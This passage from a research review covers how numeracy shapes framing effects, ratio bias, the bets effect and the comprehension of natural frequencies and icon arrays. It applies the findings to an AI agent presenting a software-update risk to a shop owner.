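| Average over three scenarios | Less numerate, gains | Less numerate, losses | More numerate, gains | More numerate, losses |
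|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference (1 = certain option, 7 = gamble) | 2.92 | 4.21 | 3.11 | 4.11 |
| Rating of the certain option (−3 to +3) | 0.73 | −0.54 | 0.35 | −0.05 |
| Rating of the gamble (−3 to +3) | −0.01 | −0.26 | −0.28 | 0.22 |

Both groups moved towards the gamble when they read about losses, the less numerate by 1.29 points and the more numerate by 1.00. The difference between the groups was not quite significant (p = 0.07), and that p-value overstates the evidence for a difference because the researchers dropped two of the five scenarios after seeing the results. Across all five, the difference was not significant. A study of 108 people also cannot rule out a small difference, for the same reason as the Polish study.

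Numeracy made a clearer difference to how people rated the certain option on its own. Wording it as a loss lowered ratings by 1.27 points among the less numerate and 0.40 points among the more numerate (p = 0.05). This resembles the exam result, as one would expect, since "200 people will be saved" describes a single outcome in positive terms.

Peters and Levin think the two groups made such similar choices through different processes. Among the more numerate, ratings of both options predicted the choice, and the frame improved the prediction only slightly. They also tended to rate the gamble higher when they read about losses, though that pattern was significant only across all five scenarios. Among the less numerate, the frame predicted the choice, but ratings of the options did not.

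The researchers also used each student's separate ratings of the options to calculate which one the student should have preferred. The calculated and actual preferences correlated moderately among the more numerate, at 0.45 on average. The correlation was only 0.09 among the less numerate, so their choices had almost nothing to do with their ratings. If the same is true of people who approve an agent's actions, a less numerate owner's approval would be weak evidence of how she values the options, even if she approves no more often than other owners.

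That result has other possible explanations. The students chose before they rated the options, so the more numerate may simply have been better at remembering their choices and giving ratings to match. The less numerate may also have found it hard to rate the options, which would make their ratings noisier. Peters and Levin found only slightly more spread in the ratings of the less numerate.

The "less numerate" students scored between 5 and 9 out of 11, and the "more numerate" students scored 10 or 11. The study therefore compares good scores with nearly perfect ones, and provides little evidence an agent could use with adults who struggle with any percentage.

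### Accountants and a debt crisis

Accountants are skilled with numbers, but risky-choice framing affected them about as much as it affected students in *High in Numeracy, High in Reflection, but Still Irrationally Biased* (Reyna, Roue and colleagues, 2025). The study gave the disease problem and a business version to 259 certified public accountants and 648 students. Each person read one problem in terms of gains and the other in terms of losses. The share who chose the gamble rose from 30% for gains to 65% for losses among the students, and from 42% to 78% among the accountants, a shift of about 35 percentage points in both groups. The accountants took more risks overall, and they were no less susceptible to framing when the problem was about business.

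Reyna and colleagues explain this with fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people rely mainly on the gist of a choice even when they understand the exact numbers. In the gains version, the gist is a choice between saving some people and perhaps saving nobody, so the certain option looks better. In the losses version, it is a choice between some people dying and perhaps nobody dying, so the gamble looks better. Neither comparison uses the numbers, so being good at arithmetic doesn't help. The researchers cite supporting experiments in which the framing effect disappeared when the problem left out the part of the gamble where nobody is saved or nobody dies.

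Careful thinking didn't reduce the effect either. The students also took the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of three puzzles that includes the bat and ball problem. The frame moved the share choosing the gamble by 19 points among students who solved none of the puzzles and by 44 points among those who solved all three.

This is good evidence that highly numerate people are affected by framing. It is weaker evidence that numeracy makes no difference, because the study lacks a clearly less numerate group. The students did as well as the accountants on the puzzles, and both groups did better than the average across 35 earlier studies.

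Fitz, Stecuła and colleagues (2024), in *Objective numeracy exacerbates framing effects from decision-making under political risk*, tested a much broader range of people: 2,813 American adults with an average numeracy score of 6.6 out of 11. In May 2023, while the US Congress was negotiating over the government's debt limit, they asked participants to choose between two deals affecting 6 million jobs. One would preserve 2 million jobs for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of preserving all 6 million. Half of the participants read the same deals in terms of jobs lost.

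After allowing for education, income, political knowledge and other differences, the researchers estimated how many people in each group would choose the gamble:

| | Jobs preserved | Jobs lost | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less numerate | 37% | 56% | 19 points |
| More numerate | 28% | 63% | 35 points |

In this study, the more numerate showed the larger framing effect. Fitz and colleagues suggest that numerate people draw more meaning from numbers and so respond more strongly to their framing. Another explanation is that some of the less numerate may have been guessing, which would pull their answers towards 50% under either wording. The results would be much the same if about 45% of the less numerate had picked at random and the rest had answered like the more numerate. That is a high proportion, especially as the researchers had already removed 650 people who failed an attention check,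 but people who find fractions confusing might well give up and guess.

Framing effects aren't always mistakes. Reyna and colleagues mention the view that the two versions of a problem can differ in meaning. Someone who describes Emily's result as "74% correct" may be hinting that it is a good score, and "200 people will be saved" could mean at least 200, so it is sensible for a listener to respond to such hints. Reyna and colleagues reply that people show framing effects even when they interpret the versions as equivalent, and their own instructions stressed that all the numbers were exact. The objection seems stronger for ordinary conversation, where people choose their words to hint at things, and an owner might reasonably assume that her agent does too.

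### Predicting one person's response

Framing affects people with both high and low numeracy. When the frame changes how a single attribute is described, it usually affects less numerate people somewhat more. In risky choices, the evidence is mixed on which group is affected more. An agent deciding how to word a request would benefit from knowing how well a person's numeracy score predicts her response.

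The gap between groups can be noticeable even when an effect accounts for only 1% of the variation. Suppose that half of the people have low numeracy and half have high, and that the average framing effect is 0.5 standard deviations, as in the meta-analysis of attribute framing. A partial eta squared of 0.01 then means that the framing effects in the two groups differ by about 0.4 standard deviations, with an effect of 0.7 for the less numerate and 0.3 for the more numerate.

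Individuals are much harder to tell apart, because people's ratings differ for many other reasons, such as how strict they are. Imagine two strangers who rate the same exam result, one after reading the positive wording and the other after reading the negative. If framing had no effect, the one with the positive wording would give the higher rating 50% of the time. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the effects above raise that to:

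- 64% for two people of unknown numeracy
- 69% for two less numerate people
- 58% for two more numerate people

Knowing their numeracy therefore improves the forecast by only about five percentage points either way. These figures already reflect measurement error in the numeracy test, so a more precise test might improve the forecast slightly more. They also treat the 0.01 estimate as exact, although Zhu and Feldman's interval runs from almost no difference to about twice that share of the variation.

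Even these figures come from comparing people who read different versions. To measure how much a frame changes one person's answers, a researcher would have to show that person both versions, and the person might notice that they are equivalent and make the answers consistent. The tasks may also be poor measures of differences between individuals. Daniel Ansari raised this point in a review of the replication plan, published with Chambers (2022), *Assessing the replicability of specific links between numeracy and decision-making*. Psychologists often favour experiments that produce a similar effect in nearly everyone, and such experiments leave few stable individual differences to measure.

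The shop owner would be somewhat more likely to judge "97% safe" and "a 3% chance of losing a day's orders" differently if she had a low numeracy score, but she might do so even with a high one.

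## Feelings about numbers, and the errors of highly numerate people

The way a probability is presented can change a decision by changing how people feel, as well as how they calculate. Psychologists call the good or bad feeling that a person attaches to an option or a number "affect". When the shop owner hears that the quick update has a 3% chance of losing a day's orders, the figure may worry her a lot or hardly at all, and her decision may depend more on that worry than on any calculation. Unrelated feelings, such as annoyance at a rude customer, may also influence her decision.

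Peters and colleagues claimed in 2006 that irrelevant feelings influence less numerate people more, and that more numerate people draw stronger or more precise feelings from numbers and from comparing one number with another. Those feelings usually help more numerate people, but sometimes lead them to a worse decision.

In a 2009 study by Peters and others, people rated hospitals. *The loss‐bet paradox* (Peters, Fennema and Tiede, 2018) cites this study as evidence that less numerate people rely more on a passing mood and less on the figures that matter.

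A survey of 5,525 American adults suggests that numerate people also have stronger feelings about numbers in everyday life. Highly numerate people were less satisfied than less numerate people if their incomes were low, but more satisfied if their incomes were higher. Perhaps numerate people compare their pay with other people's more often, though the researchers only inferred this from the pattern of answers.

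### Nine winning beans in a hundred

In one of the 2006 experiments, participants could win money by drawing a coloured jelly bean from one of two bowls. The large bowl held 9 coloured beans out of 100, and the small one held 1 out of 10. The small bowl offered the better chance, 10% against 9%, but 33% of the less numerate participants chose the large one, compared with 5% of the more numerate. Preferring the option with more winning cases despite worse odds is called ratio bias.

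People who make this choice don't always misunderstand the odds. In earlier experiments, many people preferred a bowl with 7 red beans in 100 to one with 1 in 10. They reported knowing the probabilities were against them, but they felt they had a better chance with more red beans. The appeal of seeing seven or nine winning beans is the kind of irrelevant feeling Peters and colleagues had in mind. According to Fitz and colleagues, the more numerate participants in 2006 had clearer feelings about the chance of winning itself, which may have helped them ignore the number of beans.

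In their replication, Zhu and Feldman found the same but weaker link between numeracy and ratio bias, with a Cramer's V of 0.17 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24). Cramer's V measures how closely two groupings go together, from 0 for no link to 1 for a perfect one. The original shares of 33% and 5% correspond to a V of about 0.36, if the two groups were the same size. If half of all people had low numeracy and 20% of everyone picked the worse bowl, a V of 0.17 would mean that about 27% of the less numerate and about 13% of the more numerate picked it.

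The earlier experiments found a similar but weaker pattern when a red bean meant losing money. An owner deciding whether to approve a software update might therefore worry more about "30 in 1,000" than about "3 in 100", but these studies did not test such decisions.

### How a five-cent loss improves a bet

The last of the 2006 experiments used a bet that Slovic, Peters and others had devised a few years before. Each participant rates one of two versions from 0 (not at all attractive) to 20 (extremely attractive):

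| Version | Chance of winning $9 | Otherwise | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loss | 7 in 36 | Win nothing | $1.75 |
| Small loss | 7 in 36 | Lose 5 cents | $1.71 |

The second version, with the 5-cent loss, is worth about 4 cents less on average (29/36 × 5 cents) and never pays more than the first. Yet in the original study the average rating was 14.9 with the loss and 9.4 without it. Researchers call this the bets effect. Peters and colleagues predicted in 2006 that numerate people would cause it, and found that the more numerate rated the worse version higher, while the less numerate rated the two about equally.

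The proposed explanation is that a sum of money is hard to judge alone. A probability has a fixed scale from 0 to 1, so anyone can see that 7 in 36, or 19%, is low. Nine dollars has no such scale, so without the loss, people rate the bet mainly by its poor odds. The five-cent loss gives them something to compare the prize with, and $9 is 180 times as much. People who make that comparison feel better about the $9 and so rate the whole bet higher.

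Ratings of the $9 fit this account. People rated it about neutral if they had seen the version without a loss, and quite good if they had seen the version with one. In the 2006 study, these more positive feelings accounted for part of the effect among more numerate people.

Bateman and others tested several other explanations in 2007, and Peters, Fennema and Tiede summarize the results. One explanation was that a possible loss makes the bet more exciting, but a five-cent gain in place of the loss had much the same effect, and a 25-cent loss, which should be more exciting, had a smaller one. Another was that people use the 0–20 scale differently for the two bets, so that a 15 for one and a 9 for the other don't reveal a preference. That is a reasonable worry when no one rates both bets, but the effect also appeared when people chose between the bet and a fixed amount of money. When people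 rated the two bets side by side, they preferred the one without the loss.

Another explanation that remains possible is that people compare the whole bet, not just the $9, with other bets that come to mind. A five-cent loss is about the smallest loss a bet could include, so the bet looks good among bets with losses. Winning nothing is the worst outcome among bets with only gains. This would explain why people rate the bet as much more attractive when the second outcome is "lose $0" than when it is "win $0", which the comparison of $9 with five cents doesn't obviously explain. Under both explanations, people's ratings depend on the comparisons that the wording prompts.

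Zhu and Feldman replicated the bets effect and again found it stronger among the more numerate. The partial eta squared was 0.02 (90% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.04), about twice the figure for framing and numeracy in the exam task. In two groups of equal size, that corresponds to a bets effect nearly 0.6 standard deviations larger among the more numerate.

### Accountants and actuaries

Most early participants were students, who may have had little experience with bets or money. Peters, Fennema and Tiede therefore gave the task to 58 certified public accountants at a training conference. The accountants averaged 32.5 years in the field and scored an average of 11.2 out of 14 for numeracy. Their average rating was 10.5 with the five-cent loss and 7.4 without it, a difference that just missed the usual 5% threshold (p = 0.054). The researchers describe the accountants as at least as biased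 as earlier samples. That seems too strong, because the gap of 3.1 points is smaller than the original 5.5, but decades of work with money hadn't made the effect disappear.

Eighty actuaries, whose job is to price uncertain events, also rated the worse bet higher and felt better about the $9 when the bet included a loss. In the margin, 27% of those who saw the loss wrote numbers, often starting to calculate the bet's average value, compared with 10% of those who didn't see it. Another 10% of the group that saw no loss asked what the bet would cost to play, which nobody in the other group did. Those who asked may have been looking for a figure to compare with the $9.

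A third experiment, with 605 online workers, tested whether numerate people simply pay more attention to the amounts. Printing the $9 or the five cents in larger type didn't raise ratings of the bet, and neither did putting the loss first. Asking "How much bigger is the $9 win than the 5¢ loss?" raised ratings among both the more and the less numerate. Less numerate people can evidently make the comparison, but they are less likely to make it unprompted, just as they seem less likely to turn "74% correct" into "26% wrong". The more numerate don't always make it unprompted either, or the question would have had no effect on them.

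When participants in this experiment explained their ratings, the highly numerate were about twice as likely to mention comparing the win with the loss, although few people in either group did. Participants who described more comparisons or calculations rated the bet higher. These explanations are an imperfect record of what people thought, but they are consistent with the experiment's result.

In a fourth experiment, with 458 people, the researchers tried to interrupt the habit by having some participants imagine what they would do with their $9 before rating the bet. They expected participants to think of something like the price of lunch, which would make the five-cent comparison matter less. The bets effect among the numerate did not shrink. Peters, Fennema and Tiede compare numeracy to a hammer that people use whether or not the job calls for it.

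### Inconsistent choices

The same question arises with the best-known inconsistencies in risky choice. In 1979 Kahneman and Tversky published pairs of choices that conflict with the standard economic theory of rational choice, and used them to argue for their own theory, prospect theory. In one pair, the first choice is between $3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of $4,000. Only 20% of their participants took the gamble. The second choice is between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000, and 65% took the chance of $4,000. The second choice is the first with both probabilities divided by four, so a consistent person who prefers the $3,000 in one should prefer it in both.

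Millroth, Nilsson and Juslin (2019), in *The decision paradoxes motivating Prospect Theory*, gave the 16 problems from the 1979 study to about 1,800 people, who varied more widely in numeracy than the original students. Most answered only one problem, but some answered all 16. Paradoxes in which people give extra weight to certainty appeared only among those with high numeracy. A paradox about insurance appeared at every level of numeracy, and two that compare gains with losses did not fully appear at any level. More than half of those who answered all 16 problems showed at most three of the nine paradoxes.

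This doesn't mean that less numerate people chose better. Millroth and colleagues found that their choices fit a cautious rule of minimizing the chance of the worst outcome, which in the example is winning nothing. Someone who follows this rule prefers a certain $3,000 to a gamble with a 20% chance of nothing, and prefers a 75% chance of nothing to an 80% chance. They consistently pick the $3,000, but would do the same if the other prize were $4 million. A shop owner with this rule would always choose the slow update, however much trade she lost to the closure.

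Less numerate people sometimes take more risks, though. In *Numeracy as a Predictor of Adaptive Risky Decision Making*, 114 students made 54 choices, and the risky option was worth more on average in some but not in others. The less numerate students took more risks, especially bad ones, and their choices depended less on which option was worth more. In both studies, less numerate people gave less weight to the sizes of the numbers, but this made them more cautious in one study and less cautious in the other.

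Reyna and colleagues tested a similar inconsistency, the Allais paradox, on the accountants and students whose framing effects they measured. The first choice was between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second was between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. From the first choice to the second, the share choosing the riskier option rose from 55% to 85% among the accountants and from 54% to 90% among the students. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options, so the shift is inconsistent in the same way as in Kahneman and Tversky's example. The two groups did not differ significantly, and people who did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test were no less prone to the inconsistency.

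### Numeracy and political beliefs

Numerate people might also use their skill selectively. Kahan, Peters and colleagues proposed in 2017 that people with strong reasoning skills apply them in ways that protect beliefs they value, an idea known as motivated numeracy.

Researchers gave Americans a table of results that is easy to misread. As a made-up example, suppose 200 of 300 people who used a skin cream got better, and so did 80 of 100 people who didn't use it. The cream seems to work if you look only at the 200, but the recovery rate was 67% with it and 80% without it. When the table was about a cream, highly numerate liberals and conservatives both tended to read it correctly. When the same kind of table was about gun control, highly numerate people did much better if the correct answer suited their politics. One explanation is that they accept their first impression if they like it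 and do the division only if they don't.

The evidence for this idea is weaker than its popularity suggests. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), a large study with its analysis fixed in advance, did not find good evidence for it. People did tend to favour answers that suited their politics, but that tendency did not grow with numeracy in the way the theory predicts. It would be unwise to assume that a numerate principal will be especially stubborn, or especially fair, about a risk she would rather not hear about.

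### Whether numeracy is the cause

Nearly all of this evidence is correlational. Researchers compare people who differ in numeracy, but those people also differ in schooling, intelligence and interest in puzzles, any of which could explain the results.

Intelligence is the most obvious alternative explanation, and several studies have adjusted for it. Peters and colleagues adjusted for SAT scores and concluded that general intelligence did not explain the effects of numeracy. A later study of the bets effect adjusted for vocabulary and working memory, and the fourth experiment in *The loss-bet paradox* adjusted for vocabulary, non-verbal reasoning and enjoyment of thinking. Numeracy still mattered each time. *Predicting biases in very highly educated samples* cites a wider set of studies in which numeracy predicted good decisions independently of fluid intelligence, cognitive reflection and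 control of attention. But adjusting for a test removes only what that test measures. A ten-question reasoning test measures intelligence imprecisely, so some of the effect of intelligence will still appear as an effect of numeracy.

A better test is to raise some people's numeracy and see whether their judgments change. Chesney, Shoots-Reinhard and Peters (2021), in *The Causal Impact of Objective Numeracy on Judgments*, tried this with online workers. Over six sessions of 20 to 30 minutes, one group practised estimating sums or differences, using either digits or clouds of dots. A control group practised remembering sequences of squares on a grid. Across all the groups, 321 people finished.

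The training improved numeracy only slightly. Afterwards the trained groups answered 3.9 of 7 numeracy questions correctly on average, against 3.4 in the control group, and they did no better at plain arithmetic. They also gave more consistent answers about risk. An inconsistent answer would be, for example, that someone is less likely to steal from you within five years than within one year. By one way of scoring, the average rate of inconsistency was 33% after numeracy training and 42% after memory training (p = 0.07). By another, the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.02). This is the first experimental evidence that numeracy makes such judgments more consistent, but it is modest.

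Chesney and colleagues' experiment could not show what causes the bets effect or the framing effect, because numeracy had no detectable link with either effect in this sample. Participants did both tasks after the training. If the true link with the bets effect is as strong as Zhu and Feldman found, a study of 321 people should detect it about three times in four, so the failure to detect it is only a mild reason to doubt their finding.

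Chesney and colleagues mention one other intervention study, from 2017, in which Peters and others followed psychology students for nine weeks of a compulsory statistics course. An exercise designed to make the course feel less threatening raised the students' numeracy scores and affected their health and finances. The exercise may also have raised their confidence or lowered their stress, so it is hard to attribute the later benefits to numeracy alone.

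The strongest causal evidence is about the comparison rather than numeracy. The experiment that asked some people how much bigger $9 is than five cents chose them at random, so making the comparison must have raised their ratings of the worse bet. Training people to be numerate may or may not have the same effect.

### Presenting a risk to a numerate person

The way numbers are presented can therefore still affect highly numerate people. Suppose the agent tells a numerate shop owner that the quick update will save her $400 in sales and cost five cents in electricity. Both figures could be true, but the five cents, though too small to matter, might make the $400 feel larger than it would alone and distract her from the lost orders. This example goes beyond the evidence, since researchers have studied the bets effect mainly with one small bet.

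The order of a conversation can have a similar effect, and not only on numerate people. In a 2005 study that Peters, Fennema and Tiede describe, women who first guessed their own chance of breast cancer often guessed far too high, and they felt relieved when they saw the real figure. More and less numerate women responded alike, perhaps because they all badly wanted to understand their risk. An agent that asked the owner to guess the risk before showing her the 3% might make 3% feel small.

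The bets effect disappears when people see both bets together, so the agent could also guard against it by showing both updates at once, with the risk and closure time for each. The owner could then compare the updates with each other, and would have less need to compare them with some other number the agent happened to mention.

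## Which formats help people with low numeracy catch up

Showing both updates side by side should help any owner, whatever her numeracy. But a change that helps everyone can leave less numerate people as far behind as before, or further. The comprehension gap is the difference in correct understanding between people with high and low numeracy under a given format. Suppose researchers try four formats on equal numbers of less and more numerate people and count how many understand a risk correctly. These figures are invented:

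| Format | Less numerate | More numerate | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | 70% | 55% | 30 points |
| A | 50% | 90% | 70% | 40 points |
| B | 60% | 76% | 68% | 16 points |
| C | 35% | 45% | 40% | 10 points |

Format A has the highest average understanding and improves on the original for both groups, but it widens the gap between them. Format B narrows the gap by helping less numerate people most. Format C has the smallest gap, but only because it confuses people who understood the original, so a small gap means little by itself. Format B is a good choice for an agent that doesn't know its principal's numeracy. Compared with A, it lowers average understanding by 2 points but raises understanding among less numerate people by 10.

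### Natural frequencies

*Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning* (Chapman and Liu, 2009) tested who benefits from natural frequencies by giving college students a problem about a blood test in pregnancy. In the problem, about 1% of babies have Down's syndrome, and the test is positive for 90% of the babies who have it and 1% of those who don't. The students had to work out the chance that a baby has the condition if the woman tests positive.

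With percentages, the reader has to multiply twice, add and then divide:

- Has the condition and tests positive: 1% × 90% = 0.9% of all babies
- Doesn't have it but tests positive: 99% × 1% = 0.99% of all babies
- Chance of the condition after a positive test: 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.99) = 47.6%

Natural frequencies start from a group of 10,000 babies:

- 100 have the condition, and 90 of them test positive
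- 9,900 don't have it, and 99 of them test positive
- Chance of the condition after a positive test: 90 ÷ (90 + 99) = 90 ÷ 189 = 47.6%

With counts, the reader doesn't have to multiply. She still has to realise that the 189 babies with positive tests are the group that matters, and then add and divide.

Each student solved one problem in percentages and one in counts. The other problem was about drunk driving and car accidents. The analysis split 346 students into two groups by their scores on the eleven-question numeracy test (the abstract gives the total as 342). These are the shares who answered correctly:

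| Problem and format | Less numerate | More numerate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood test, percentages | 0% | 1% | 1 point |
| Blood test, counts | 7% | 27% | 20 points |
| Drunk driving, percentages | 1% | 7% | 6 points |
| Drunk driving, counts | 10% | 31% | 21 points |

The counts helped both groups but widened the absolute gap between them, as the invented format A does. Their effect on the relative gap is less clear. In the driving problem, the more numerate were seven times as likely as the less numerate to be right with percentages and three times as likely with counts. But the "seven times" is very uncertain, because the 1% of the less numerate who were right with percentages is about one student.

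Chapman and Liu describe a similar result from 2006, in which presenting the blood-test problem with counts helped obstetricians but not midwives, pregnant women or the women's companions.

Many students answered 90%, which is the share of affected babies who test positive. When the problem used counts, another common answer was 90 out of 10,000, which has the correct numerator but uses the whole population as the denominator. Chapman and Liu suggest that less numerate people may not understand what a probability within a subgroup is, or may not know which numbers to use.

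They contrast their result with a 2007 study by Peters and others, in which people compared hospital staffing. Some saw the number of patients per nurse, where lower is better, and others saw the number of nurses per 100 patients, where higher is better. The second version helped the less numerate and made little difference to the more numerate. Understanding the figures was enough to answer that task, whereas the blood-test problem also required a calculation. Perhaps a format narrows the gap when it removes the need for a step that less numerate people would miss, and widens it when readers still have to do that step.

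The missing step may have more to do with reading than with arithmetic. Sirota, Navarrete and Juanchich (2024), in *When intuitive Bayesians need to be good readers*, ran seven experiments with 4,909 adults, using problems much like the blood test. They kept the counts and rewrote the sentences. The standard wording uses phrases such as "12 of every 15 such women" and leaves the reader to work out which women these are. The researchers named the group each time, and introduced the false alarms with "in addition to those 12 women" to hint that the reader should add the two numbers. They also rewrote the question so that the groups appear in the same order as in the answer.

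| Correct answers | Percentages | Counts, standard wording | Counts, new wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 3% | 1% | 11% |
| Experiment 3 | 3% | 2% | 12% |
| Experiment 4 | not tested | 2% | 28% |
| Experiment 7 | 0.5% | 4% | 13% |

In Experiment 3, the new version also explained why false alarms occur, but the explanation seems to have added nothing. Counts beat percentages only when the wording was clear, and clear wording wasn't enough without natural frequencies. In Experiment 6, 23% solved the reworded problem with natural frequencies, but only 4% solved it with frequencies that didn't show the real sizes of the groups.

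In the fifth experiment, people also did the same calculation as plain arithmetic, and 87% got it right. Only 21% solved the word problem, even with the new wording. Most people could evidently do the arithmetic but didn't know which calculation the problem required. The main obstacle came before the calculation, as in the school research that Tout et al. cite.

Sirota and colleagues counted only exact answers as correct, and a looser rule would have been misleading. In the first experiment the right answer was 1.9%, and 84 people who read the standard counts answered between 1% and 2%. Only two of them had worked it out, while seventy had repeated the share of the population with the disease.

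These experiments compared wordings rather than levels of numeracy, so they can't show whether clear wording helps less numerate people catch up. Even with the most successful wording, more than 70% of people got the wrong answer. When an agent can work out the result of such a problem, it should therefore give its principal the result instead of the parts, whatever the format. If a virus scanner flags a file on the shop's computer, the agent should tell the owner that about half of flagged files turn out to be infected, rather than how often the scanner catches a virus and how often it raises a false alarm.

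### Icon arrays

There is better evidence that icon arrays narrow the gap. *Using Visual Aids to Improve Communication of Risks about Health* (Garcia-Retamero, Okan and Cokely, 2012) describes a study by Garcia-Retamero and Galesic with national samples of 513 people in the United States and 534 in Germany. Participants read about Estatin, an invented drug for people with high cholesterol. In one version, 80 of the 800 patients who did not take the drug died of a heart attack, compared with 5 of the 100 who took it.

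The drug halves the risk of death, from 10% (80 of 800 untreated patients) to 5% (5 of 100 treated patients). Someone who compares only the deaths, 80 and 5, will think that it prevents 94% of them. Psychologists call this mistake denominator neglect because the person ignores the group sizes, which are the denominators. In another version, 40 of 800 treated patients and 10 of 100 untreated patients died, so the same mistake makes the drug look useless or even harmful.

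Participants estimated how many of 1,000 patients would die with the drug and how many without it. The researchers used the two answers to calculate the reduction each person had in mind, and counted it as correct only if it was exactly half. Some participants also saw two icon arrays, with a circle for every patient and the deaths in black. The table gives the share whose answers were wrong:

| | Less numerate | More numerate | Gap |
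|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal groups, numbers only | 74% | 26% | 48 points |
| Unequal groups, numbers and icon arrays | 42% | 15% | 27 points |
| Equal groups, numbers only | 56% | 6% | 50 points |

Icon arrays helped both groups and cut the gap between them almost in half, like the invented format B. They removed about the same proportion of errors in each group, 43% among less numerate people and 42% among more numerate people. The gap shrank because less numerate people made more errors to begin with. They still benefited, but this isn't evidence that icon arrays suit them especially well.

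Making the two groups the same size also helped, but it did not narrow the gap between more and less numerate people. More than half of the less numerate still answered incorrectly, although they only had to repeat the two numbers of deaths. Some of them may not have understood what they were being asked.

Icon arrays may also help people who struggle with the language. In another study that Garcia-Retamero and colleagues describe, 96 Polish immigrants to Britain read about the drug in Polish or in English. When reading in English, they neglected the denominators more, and icon arrays improved their accuracy more. This is encouraging because most adults with low numeracy also have low literacy, though reading a second language isn't the same as reading poorly in one's first. Icon arrays help less when people have trouble reading graphs.

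Pictures can change feelings as well as understanding. In *Too Worried to Judge*, Colomé, Rodríguez-Ferreiro and Tubau (2018) gave 143 psychology students in Barcelona statistics on breast cancer and high blood pressure, either as icon arrays of human figures or as written natural frequencies. The students found the icons easier to understand. On a scale from 1 to 8, they rated the difficulty of the breast cancer statistics at 3.0 on average with icons and 4.1 with written frequencies.

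With icons, however, the less numerate students found the breast cancer information more worrying than the more numerate did (5.8 versus 4.8). With written frequencies, both groups averaged about 5. The test of whether the icons' effect depended on numeracy and the disease just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051), so this result needs repeating. The format did not change how strongly the students would recommend screening. The extra worry might matter more to a shop owner, whose views on software updates are less settled than most people's views on cancer.

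Animated graphics seem to be worse than still ones. Zikmund-Fisher, Witteman and colleagues (2012), in *Animated Graphics for Comparing Two Risks*, asked 4,198 American adults to choose between two invented treatments for thyroid cancer. Both worked equally well and caused fatigue in 11% of patients. One caused mouth and throat problems in 16% of patients and the other in 14%, so the second was the better choice. Each person saw one of ten versions of an icon array. In the plainest, the coloured squares were grouped at the bottom of a still grid. In others, they appeared one by one, were scattered, moved around, or settled into a group.

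None of the eight animations did significantly better than the plain grid, and most did worse on at least one measure. The worst had scattered squares that the reader had to shuffle by pressing a button:

| | Plain grid | Shuffled by the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the better treatment, less numerate | 74% | 73% |
| Chose the better treatment, more numerate | 85% | 68% |
| Knew which treatment caused more throat problems, less numerate | 47% | 35% |
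| Knew which treatment caused more throat problems, more numerate | 65% | 49% |

When people chose a treatment, shuffling the squares closed the gap by making the more numerate do worse, much as the invented format C does. Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues suspect that numerate people count the squares, which is hard when the squares are moving. They measured numeracy by self-ratings, so the two groups differ partly in confidence. People also liked the shuffled squares much less than the plain grid. A later commentary that draws on a much wider review reaches the conclusion stated in its title, *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability*.

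### The Making Numbers Meaningful reviews

That wider review is the Making Numbers Meaningful project, which searched for experiments up to 2020 that compared ways of presenting health numbers to the public. It found 316 articles on probabilities. Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker (2025), in *How to Make Sense of the Making Numbers Meaningful Systematic Review*, explain that the team recorded a separate finding for each pair of formats and each outcome in a study. For example, a study of percentages, icon arrays and bar charts has three pairs of formats, so it yields nine findings if it measures memory, the ability to spot the best treatment and the choice of treatment.

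"Understanding" can mean finding a number on the page, remembering it a week later or calculating with it, and a format that helps with one may not help with another. Two experts rated the credibility of each finding from 1 to 10, and the team then graded each group of similar findings. A "strong" grade required at least two credible findings that largely agreed.

Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025), in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, cover 218 findings on how well people find, remember, compare and calculate with single probabilities. Most of the evidence was too thin or inconsistent to support a conclusion. The main exceptions are:

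| Conclusion | Grade |
|---|---|
| People calculate more accurately when frequencies have the same denominator | Strong |
| People remember icon arrays of human figures better than arrays of blocks | Strong |
| People can tell which group survives longer more easily from a survival curve than from a mortality curve | Strong |
| People calculate more accurately with numbers and a graphic together than with either alone | Moderate |
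| People compare risks more easily when the coloured icons are grouped than when they are scattered | Moderate |

The review could not determine whether percentages or frequencies are easier to remember or calculate with. It also found conflicting evidence on whether adding an icon array to a number helps people find or remember it. The Estatin result is good evidence about comparing groups of different sizes, but it doesn't show that icon arrays improve every kind of understanding.

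None of these graded conclusions distinguishes between people with low and high numeracy. Ancker and colleagues say that success at calculations probably depends partly on numeracy, but their grades describe the average reader. An average can hide a widening gap, as the invented table shows. It can also hide a gap that stays the same. Equal denominators earned a strong grade but didn't change the gap in the Estatin study. *Comparing the impact of an icon array versus a bar graph* notes that researchers have tested few graphical formats with patients who have lower numeracy and graph literacy.

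The evidence on behaviour is weaker still. Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025), in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, count 282 findings on how large or worrying a risk seems, but only 67 on what people do or intend to do. Only stating a risk as "1 in N", adding anecdotes, and framing had moderate or strong evidence of changing intentions or behaviour, and all three can change how a risk feels without making it clearer.

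Many of the studies measured only people's immediate reactions. This is a serious limitation for an anti-smoking campaign, which has to change habits over years, but it matters less for an agent's request, which the owner answers within minutes of reading it. However, most participants, unlike the owner, were only imagining a decision.

### Expert advice on the details

The International Patient Decision Aid Standards group advises people who write leaflets and websites that help patients choose a treatment. In 2021 nine experts updated its advice on numbers. Bonner, Trevena and colleagues set out the basic principles in *Current Best Practice for Presenting Probabilities in Patient Decision Aids* and acknowledge that they relied on their own expertise rather than a systematic search. Zikmund-Fisher belonged to both this group and the Making Numbers Meaningful team, so the two are not fully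 independent. Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker have begun to check the group's 35 recommendations against the reviews. They report strong support for some and mixed, weak or no evidence for others.

Both teams favour using the same denominator when comparing risks. Garcia-Retamero and colleagues describe an experiment by Yamagishi in which people thought a cancer that killed 1,286 of every 10,000 people (about 13%) was a bigger risk than one that killed 24.14 of every 100 (about 24%). Bonner and colleagues add that 100 is easier to understand and remember than 10,000.

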